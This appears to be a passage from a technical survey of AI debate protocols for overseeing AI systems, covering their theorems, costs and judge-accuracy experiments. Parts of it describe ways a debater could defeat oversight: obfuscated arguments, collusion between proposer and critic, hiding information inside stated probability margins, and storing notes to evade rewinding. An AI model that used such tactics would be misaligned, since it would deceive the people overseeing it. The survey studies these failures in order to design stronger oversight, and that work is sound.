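Suppose the right answer is no, so the computation outputs yes at most a third of the time. If a lying proposer misstates every probability by at most 1/(150K), it raises the chance of a yes by at most 1/150, which is too little to matter. To raise it further, the proposer has to misstate at least one probability by more than 1/(150K), and the critic can stop the debate there. The judge then has to measure a single probability to a precision of roughly 1/K. As in an opinion poll, halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, so the number of human answers grows with K². It doesn't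 grow with T, because the judge examines only one step however many there are.

A longer transcript requires more computation from the debaters, because each has to estimate all T probabilities, which takes on the order of K²T log T operations. The judge's reading time also grows slightly, with log T, because the steps of a longer transcript need longer addresses. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

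K can be large when a conclusion requires many separate judgments to all come out as yes. Suppose there are 1,000 such judgments, and everyone would say yes to each. If one person in a thousand changed their answer to each question, the chance that all 1,000 come out as yes would fall from 100% to 37%. K is then about as large as T, and the protocol saves the judge no work. The theorem guarantees a saving only when K is well below the square root of T. If the conclusion required only a majority of the 1,000 judgments, the same change would have no noticeable effect, and K would be small.

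The number of judgments can be enormous even when it doesn't depend on T. With K = 1, the constants in the published proof require the stated probability to be within 1/600 of the raters' answers, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to check this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also proved the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result is better evidence about how the required resources grow than about how much a real debate would need.

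#### What it covers and what it costs

The proposer can also choose the solution. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, it can devise a plan for answering, justify the plan and carry it out, and the critic can object to any step. The protocol therefore covers every problem whose solution people could check by reading a complete argument of polynomial length, even if nobody reads all of it. These are the problems in NP and MA when the checking program may consult human judgment.

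The drawback is that somebody has to write the complete argument. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The debaters also have to predict human judgments accurately, and the proof does not cover judges who make systematic errors.

The permitted margin around each probability creates a separate problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a proposer can shift its stated probabilities within that margin to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift is too small to make the proposer lose the debate, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The transcript can therefore serve another purpose even when the verdict is right.

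### Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate is attractive because the proposer only has to fill in the disputed part of the argument, but it is vulnerable to obfuscation because the critic has to choose the part that contains the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the recursion and moves this burden to the proposer. The critic only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the proposer has to show where the estimates are wrong. If neither can locate an error, the critic wins.

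The debate proceeds as follows.

1. The proposer answers the question yes or no, and the critic states the probability of yes. The proposer gets a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their answers depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim.
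4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the proposer named, the proposer gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the proposer loses it. The critic's reward is always the opposite.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces the critic's new estimate.

Suppose the proposer claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The critic runs a primality test and gives the claim a probability near zero. The proposer then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. The critic doesn't know which of these claims is false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates agree with its first one, so the proposer hasn't gained anything yet.

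The proposer now has to pick an interval and say which way the 90% is wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero. In the older recursive debate, the critic would have had to name the interval containing the factor.

#### Stability

A dishonest critic can also use this arrangement to attack a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. If the argument needs all of them, the small doubts add up to a large one. Honest proposers are safe from this only if their arguments are stable. A decomposition of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the changes are correlated.

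Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. The claim fails if a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong. If those errors fall at random among the favourable studies, each of these studies has a 1/4 chance of being wrong while the claim is certain to be wrong, so the stability ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q, because a single error in a random place is enough to overturn it.

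The first version of the main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who had joined the three original authors, found the error and fixed it in a revision dated 23 July 2026 (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The original definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, the chances that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The new one limits changes in marginal probabilities, the chances for each subclaim taken alone. The two can be very different. In the example with ten intervals, each claim is 90% likely on its own, but the last has no chance of being true if the other nine are.

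#### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness, one of the corrected theorem's two parts, guarantees that an honest proposer can earn a positive reward. If the proposer can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable decomposition, then against any critic, however powerful, it can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over the debate's randomness, where d is the number of rounds of recursion. A lying critic either contradicts itself at some point or is wrong in front of the human judge. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round so that the critic's loss at that point outweighs anything it gained earlier.

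Soundness means that wrong answers lower the proposer's reward. For every proposer strategy there is a critic, using not too much more computation, that limits the proposer's average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. A proposer that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn at most about 80% of what a fully honest one can. Soundness doesn't require stability. If the proposer can find only unstable decompositions, the protocol rejects its argument even when the answer is right.

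The stability requirement excludes some important arguments. A long mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails, so it is about as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs in Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The protocol covers questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check in full, provided the proposer can break the proof into stable parts whose answers it knows.

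To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the critic by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them repeatedly. Whenever the proposer could tell the critic's probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities in the direction that removes the difference. They show that a limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable small critic exists, but training still has to find one.

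With q subclaims, that critic's size grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, because it tracks every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the proposer has to split each claim into only a few parts at a time. The rewards also shrink as the recursion deepens, and training at depth d needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. In the older recursive debate, a critic choosing subclaims at random would need about qᵈ debates, which can be many more.

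The guarantee relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the proposer) commits to a strategy and the other (the critic) responds to it. If the proposer can nearly always find stable, answerable decompositions, then it answers almost all questions correctly at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. The order matters because the proof fixes the proposer's strategy before constructing the critic, so a different proposer may need a different critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer.

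Correctness here is also an average over the training questions. The proposer has an incentive to be right on most of them, but the outcome of any one debate is only weak evidence about the question debated.

### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, which works for the same stable problems but gives a guarantee for each question separately. The critic now checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors, rather than estimating probabilities. If the argument isn't too sensitive, the critic picks a subclaim at random.

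In their example, the proposer is an AI system that wrote a research paper, and one of the paper's assumptions is justified if most published papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers and the proposer says that 66 support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim would overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in fifty.

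| What the proposer claims | What the conclusion needs | Fewest false claims that would overturn it | Chance that one check finds a false claim | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | a majority | 17 | at least 17 in 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | a majority | 1 | at least 1 in 50 | 50 |
| 99 of 99 papers support it | all of them | 1 | at least 1 in 99 | 99 |

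The last column is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all subclaims that meets this condition. In the 66-paper case, each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The sensitivity is at most ρ exactly when the decomposition is ρ-stable, which is why both protocols cover the same problems.

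The debate uses these weights in the following way.

1. The proposer answers the question.
2. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as majority vote, these answers must imply the claim.
3. The critic computes the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights, and the debate returns to step 2.
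5. After d levels, the human judge answers the remaining question directly. The proposer loses if it gave a different answer.

If the proposer's main claim is false, some of its answers about the subclaims must be false, and correcting them would overturn the claim. By construction, these false answers have a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a total weight of at most ρ, so the critic picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each further level, so a single run catches a lying proposer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

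With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would have to check 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, questions at the bottom level. Without the limit on sensitivity, the proposer could rest every claim on a bare majority of 50 subclaims, and the chance of catching a lie in one run could be as low as 1 in 312 million.

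A dishonest proposer still survives most single runs, so the protocol depends on repetition and on a reliable judge. If the human judgment at the bottom of the debate is always right, an honest proposer never loses, so a single loss proves that the proposer was dishonest. But if the judge wrongly rejected a correct answer once in a thousand runs, an honest proposer would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 4,700 runs without a loss. The theorem does not cover this case, because it defines the correct answer as whatever the judge says.

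#### A stronger equilibrium

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest proposer with a stable decomposition wins every run. An honest critic follows the same short procedure against every liar and, given enough runs, almost always wins. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the right critic strategy could depend on the proposer in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training for a dominant strategy to be more stable and tractable.

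The guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it holds for each question and not just on average. The critic only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. It doesn't have to be able to find out which ones are false. This removes the difficulty that obfuscated arguments rely on, but it also means rejecting any argument that is too sensitive. The proposer still has to know the answers to its own subclaims.

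#### Why no similar protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and all the questions at the bottom are different, any method that uses human judgment only as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to reach the right verdict reliably. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a method that is right 99% of the time must ask at least 1,004 questions.

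Suppose the main claim is true and a checker asks m questions. There is always a set of bottom-level answers that would make the claim false if reversed, but the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about anything in that set. If it doesn't, it can't distinguish the true case from the false one. The proof lets the checker see the whole tree of subclaims and gives it an honest critic, so a checker without that help would do no better.

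The lower bound includes every human judgment that the critic predicts for itself, as well as those that the judge requests from people. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human judgment if the oracle's answers are fixed, because the critic may have worked through all 99⁵ answers to choose the question that the judge asks.

The bound leaves two possible ways to handle more sensitive arguments. A protocol might make better use of the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer, or it might use the judge's internal workings instead of treating the judge as a black box. Classical proof systems gain much of their power by working with the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would require something like reading the code behind a person's decisions. But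 developers have the code and weights of an AI judge, and the lower bound does not apply to protocols that use them.

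## What the theorems do and do not guarantee for each role

Most debate theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy in a particular game. A developer who uses debate to train a model also needs training to find that strategy. A developer who uses debate to check an answer needs a critic that uses the strategy. A developer who uses debate to get a better answer needs a debater that can find one, and the theorems assume this ability.

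### Training: the debaters have to learn the strategy

The proofs usually assume that both debaters know how the judge will respond to any argument, whereas models in training have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner and colleagues analyse debate as a learning problem. They argue that AI systems probably outdo people by learning facts that people haven't, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, rather than by solving the hardest cases of hard problems.

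In each round of the model, a question arrives, the proposer answers yes or no, the debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the right answer, defined as the one a proposer could defend against every reply. They know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges.

The critic's goal strongly affects whether the proposer learns the right answer. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and the proposer can choose between two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever the critic replies. The other is weak, so the judge adopts whatever answer the critic gives. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic contests the answer, the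 proposer loses and tries something else, but if the critic agrees, the proposer wins and gives the same wrong answer in every later round.

A critic that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to contest, because in the worst case the proposer has a decisive argument every time and the critic loses whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the critic's losses in rounds it could have won, a measure called regret. A critic that minimises regret always contests, and the proposer then finds the right combination after 1.5 failures on average. The problem is less serious in ordinary training, which maximises average reward, because a critic that contests wins more often than one that agrees.

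Even with this better goal, opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In another example, the judge always gives the right verdict on one question, e, whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is no, but the proposer wins only by guessing which of two arguments works for that question, and one question gives no clue about the next. If every question is new, any proposer loses half its debates on average. A proposer that guesses randomly every time it sees e does no worse than that, so it counts as optimal. If e then comes up in all T rounds, this proposer gives about T/2 wrong answers. Debaters that cooperate to give few wrong answers make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on e reveals the answer.

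The theorem shows that worst-case regret doesn't distinguish this proposer from one that remembers the first verdict on e and makes at most one mistake. It doesn't show that opposed debaters are unable to learn. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters, but in their model the number of wrong answers is hidden from everyone, so a developer couldn't use it directly as a reward.

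### A few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers

For each set of possible judges, Lechner and colleagues define d as the number of wrong answers that the best cooperating debaters who don't randomise would give on the hardest sequence of questions if the judge never erred. When the judge misjudges k rounds, the number of wrong answers can grow to the order of dk.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always rules no, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument makes the judge rule yes. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during the search, they are wrong d times. If the judge mistakenly rules no the first k times it should rule yes, an argument has to fail k + 1 times before the debaters can discard it, so the search takes k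 + 1 times as long and produces k + 1 times as many wrong answers.

In the example, no strategy avoids growth of this order. For any set of judges, a strategy based on majority votes keeps the average number of wrong answers below 16dk. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after every round except k corrupted ones, the learner makes about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

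With d = 10, the bound in the proof means that misjudging 2.5% of rounds can make about a quarter of the answers wrong. In ordinary online learning, the error rate would approach 2.5%. The misjudged rounds in this proof are chosen to do as much damage as possible, but random ones can also prevent learning. In another example, the debaters have to learn one fact, and they give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of the rounds always produce the wrong verdict, yes and no verdicts become equally common, and the debaters can only guess.

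Lechner and colleagues built these sets of judges to prove a theoretical point and don't estimate d for a real judge. Their results show that a judge's accuracy doesn't by itself limit how often a model trained on its verdicts will be wrong.

### Reaching an equilibrium

An earlier paper, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), leaves out the problem of the unknown judge and studies how debaters could reach an equilibrium when there are too many possible arguments to list. It treats each possible message as a move, so 1,000-bit messages give N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves. A debater's regret is how much more it would have earned by sending the best single message every time. If the average regret of both debaters shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

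A known algorithm can do this using an oracle that adds random noise to the payoffs and then finds the best reply to the opponent's past play. Its total regret over T rounds is on the order of √(T ln N). Ignoring constant factors, average regret with 1,000-bit messages falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. Without the noise, efficient algorithms can't in general avoid regret on the order of √N, which is far too large to be useful for messages of this length.

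Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, consider games where only r of the N moves are good. Their algorithm finds those moves, and its regret, by a stricter measure, depends on r instead of N. They assume that every good move earns more than every bad one, whatever the opponent does. This is plausible if the good moves are grammatical sentences and the bad ones are gibberish, but less so if they are true and false arguments, because a fluent false argument can win if the critic misses the flaw.

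Both papers fix the payoffs in advance, and neither establishes whether the equilibrium answer is true. The oracle also supplies the best reply to an opponent, and finding that reply is a large part of what training has to achieve. When Chen and colleagues added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions, the judge chose the right answer more often. They didn't train the debaters, so the experiment provides little evidence about convergence.

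The type of equilibrium also matters. When honesty is a dominant strategy, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, what a critic learns against one proposer remains correct against the next. With the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, the critic's probability estimates may stop working each time training changes the proposer, and wrong answers can earn high rewards until the critic adapts.

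A dominant strategy can still be slow to learn. A lying proposer may lose only about one run in a thousand to a critic that plays correctly, and none to an untrained one. The honest proposer's advantage is then so small that it might take a long time to show up in training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does not include a training experiment to test whether the dominant strategy is easier to learn in practice.

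Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the proposer's average reward to tell whether prover-estimator training has worked. If the proposer can't find stable arguments whose subclaims it can answer, its reward should fall below a known threshold. But this works only if the critic is well trained, because a weak critic would let the proposer earn a high reward for wrong answers.

### Checking: the opponent has to try to win

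When a developer uses debate to check one answer, soundness means that some critic strategy defeats a wrong answer. The verdict is good evidence only if the deployed critic uses that strategy. If the critic can't find the error or is colluding with the proposer, the judge hears no serious objection.

Repeating the debate doesn't solve this problem. In the October 2026 protocol, a critic that always picks a true subclaim will never catch an error, however many times the debate is run. But the critic in that protocol only does a fixed calculation and then a random draw, so when the rule for combining subclaims is simple, the developer could use an ordinary program as the critic instead of a model.

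As Holland and colleagues show, even a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys.

### When the judge sees only some of the facts

Two debaters who both try to win can still mislead a judge who has time for only part of the evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a model in which both debaters know all the facts. Each debater gives a number between 0 and 1 as its answer, then they take turns revealing N facts each. The judge starts with accurate background probabilities, updates them on the revealed facts, and favours the answer closer to the resulting estimate. The debaters have no reason to lie about a fact, because the judge can check it and penalise the lie.

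If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate favours the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them. With N + 1 relevant facts, the worst-case error can be as large as possible.

Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts work. Each part has an even chance of working, and in fact they all do. With ten turns each, the honest debater can show that ten parts work, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the machine a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. The opponent's strategy works because it never has to say which part is broken. If it had to name one, as the critic does in cross-examination, the judge could settle the debate by checking that part. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out such commitments, which they think are probably critical to debate's success.

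On some questions, the judge stays uncertain until the end. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of parts work, the judge learns nothing useful until the last part is known. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest debater needs several turns to rebut.

A result that depends on who speaks last is a warning sign. If the judge's final estimate changes when the debaters swap places, the error under optimal play can be at least half the size of that change. A developer can check for this change without knowing the right answer.

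But the judge can be wrong even when the order makes no difference. This can happen when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because each side reveals its strongest ones. Suppose each debater has three turns and the judge starts at even odds. The true answer has 20 pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and the false answer has three that each quadruple the odds in its favour. At the end of the debate, the judge favours the false answer by 8 to 1, although all the evidence together favours the true one by 16,384 to 1. The judge in this model treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance. A judge who allowed for the debaters' choice of evidence might do better.

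### Checking without an opponent

Single-prover proofs do not need a critic that tries to win. *How to Avoid Debate* adapts them to procedures that consult people many times, provided the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers changed.

The prover supplies a claimed answer to every question the procedure would ask a person, and then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false. The judge can therefore check a random sample of the answers by asking people the same questions. With ε = 1%, checking 300 answers catches a wrong result at least 95% of the time.

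The prover might change its answers depending on which ones the judge asks to see. Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this by making it first send checksums, which are short codes that tie it to one set of answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the judge controlling the computer that runs the prover. After the prover has worked out its answers, the judge saves the prover's state, asks for one answer, restores the saved state, and asks for another, so no reply can depend on the other requests. Cross-examination gets a similar effect by questioning copies of the prover, but it needs an honest opponent to choose the questions. Rewinding fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore.

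Guan and colleagues tested the method on procedures that consult a small program for recognising handwritten digits. The largest would have consulted it 67 million times. The judge typically needed about 76 consultations to check a result, and its chance of accepting a wrong one was at most about one in a trillion. So few checks can give that much certainty only if a large share of the program's answers would have to be false to change the result.

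No method of this kind works for every procedure. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, based on procedures where every answer matters and the judge would have to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making procedures more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human error but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. If a result needs 100 yes answers, one false answer can overturn it, and with three people per question, two false answers out of 300 can.

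Robust procedures also have low sensitivity in the sense used by the October 2026 debate protocol. Single-prover methods differ from debate mainly in that they need the whole procedure written out in advance, while debaters can decide how to break down a question as they go. A single prover might therefore suit a fixed procedure for determining which laws a company has broken, but debate is a better fit for a research project whose methods have to be chosen along the way.

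### Problem solving: a debater has to be able to find the answer

The theorems all assume that the proposer can already find the right answer. The proofs show how it can then convince a weaker judge. They don't show that two debaters who are both wrong will reach the right answer by debating, or that debating is a better use of computation than making more separate attempts at the problem.

Debate could still help select an answer. If a model is right on 10% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include at least one right answer about 65% of the time, and a perfect check would find it. The other 35% of the time, all ten attempts are wrong, so selecting among them can't produce a right answer.

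The debaters in Lechner and colleagues' model cooperate, but they improve by learning from the judge's verdicts over many rounds. The model treats them as a single learner, so neither learns from the other's arguments.

The table matches the results to the roles they support. None of them directly supports problem solving.

| Result | Main assumptions | Role supported |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem (2018) | Debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power; the judge is right about every step | Training and checking, in an idealised case |
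| Doubly-efficient debate | The proposer can write out the full argument; the critic looks for errors | Checking; training if the debaters learn their strategies |
| Prover-estimator debate | The proposer has stable arguments and can answer the subclaims; the critic keeps up with the proposer | Training, with correctness averaged over questions |
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | The same stability and ability to answer subclaims; a reliable judge; many runs | Checking individual answers; training |
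| *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* | The debaters know the set of possible judges | Training, mainly by showing how it can fail |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed payoffs; an oracle that finds best replies | Training, but only for reaching an equilibrium |
| Kovařík and Carey | Debaters reveal only true facts; the judge starts with accurate probabilities | Checking, when the debate has room for all the relevant facts |
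| *How to Avoid Debate* (robust case) and Guan and colleagues | A robust procedure written out in advance | Checking without a critic |

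## Testing whether a debate helps the judge

Using debate to train a model or check its outputs requires a judge who is right more often with the debate than without it. A developer can test this before training anything by running debates on questions with known answers and counting the judge's mistakes.

### Setting up the comparison

The debaters should be stronger than the judge, as they would be in use. The proposer should get enough questions wrong that a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. Neither the judge nor the debaters see the ground truth, which the developer uses only to score the verdicts.

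An unreliable answer key can make the test misleading. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faults in the benchmark, and an automated review then flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One task is to produce a series that covers a range of dates, including the first and the last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the official test passes only code that gives nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten and the judge agreed, so its verdict counted as wrong.

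The developer also needs several baselines, because a judge can improve for reasons unrelated to the critic.

| Condition | What the judge sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge solves the task | The question | How hard the task is for the judge |
| Answer alone | The question and the proposer's answer | How well the judge can check without help |
| Consultancy | The answer and the proposer's defence of it | The effect of one-sided argument |
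| Single critique | The answer and the critic's first message | The value of the critic |
| Full debate | The answer, the critique and the later speeches | The value of rebuttals |

The proposer's answers should be the same in every condition, so any change in the verdicts comes from what the judge read. The answer-alone condition is the closest to ordinary RLAIF. It is also an important check on the consultancy comparison, because a persuasive consultant can make the judge perform worse than it would with no argument.

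Debate might help just because a second speaker gives the judge another view. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge's accuracy on easy questions was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate.

Language models used as judges also have biases that can distort the results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. To reduce these effects, the researchers limited the length of the arguments and had the judge read each debate with the answers in both orders.

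#### Letting the debaters choose their side

Many experiments assign the consultant's side at random, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right half the time. A judge does much better by trusting a consultant that chose its own answer. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, such consultants chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where the judge had the same information as the consultant.

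Randomly assigning sides hurts debate less than consultancy, because one of the two debaters always argues for the right answer. Open consultancy is therefore the fairer baseline, and also closer to training, where the proposer gives its own answer. Assigned sides still help show what happens when a model tries to mislead the judge, which is why Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used them in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

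A debate can also let the critic choose whether to agree with the answer, as Elasky and colleagues did. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, even when the answer was right.

#### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. One judge accepts all of them. Another accepts 50 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Both judges are 70% accurate, but only the second can tell right answers from wrong ones.

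Macro-F1 separates them. It starts with a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts, accept and reject:

F1 = 2h / (2h + a + b)

Here h is how often the judge gave that verdict correctly, a is how often the judge gave it incorrectly, and b is how often the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two verdicts. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.82 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The other judge gets 0.77 and 0.57, for a macro-F1 of 0.67.

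Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who accepts everything. This matters when comparing debate with consultancy, because a one-sided defence makes judges more likely to do so. But macro-F1 doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so the developer should also report each separately.

### Experiments that hid information from the judge

For years, researchers showed the debaters something that the judge couldn't see. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only four or six pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

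The experiment had no condition in which a single program picked every pixel, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the opponent and how much from choosing informative pixels. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. An honest program couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

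The next experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. In one condition, the workers also saw excerpts that hired writers had picked to support each answer. In another, they saw both the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. They were most accurate with the excerpts alone and least accurate with neither excerpts nor arguments.

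Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the team added rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Wrong answers rose from 17.5% to 20.7%, but this difference disappeared when the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

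Debate did better in two studies where the judges could not read the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Khan and colleagues used a similar design with language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Both teams assigned each debater a side.

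| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

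Debate showed no sign of an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one. An experiment with a model this unpersuasive can make consultancy look safer than it would be with a model that had learned to persuade.

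Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies, because the extra persuasion in consultancies helped the wrong answers more than the right ones. The debate result is encouraging for training, which would constantly push debaters to be persuasive, though choosing among ready-made arguments is a much weaker pressure.

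#### How much came from the hidden text

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge gained 28 points from debate, out of the 44.5 it would have gained from reading the story. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. The judge did better when the debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue. It did worse when they could only argue, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it.

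The opponent still mattered, since consultants could quote the story too. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates and consultancies in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't gotten the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to show that evidence. In 46% of the failed debates, though, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

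These results support using debate to find relevant passages in material that the judge has no time to read. They are weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem but can't tell whether the answer is right, as is usually the case when marking a proof or a short program.

### When the judge sees the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

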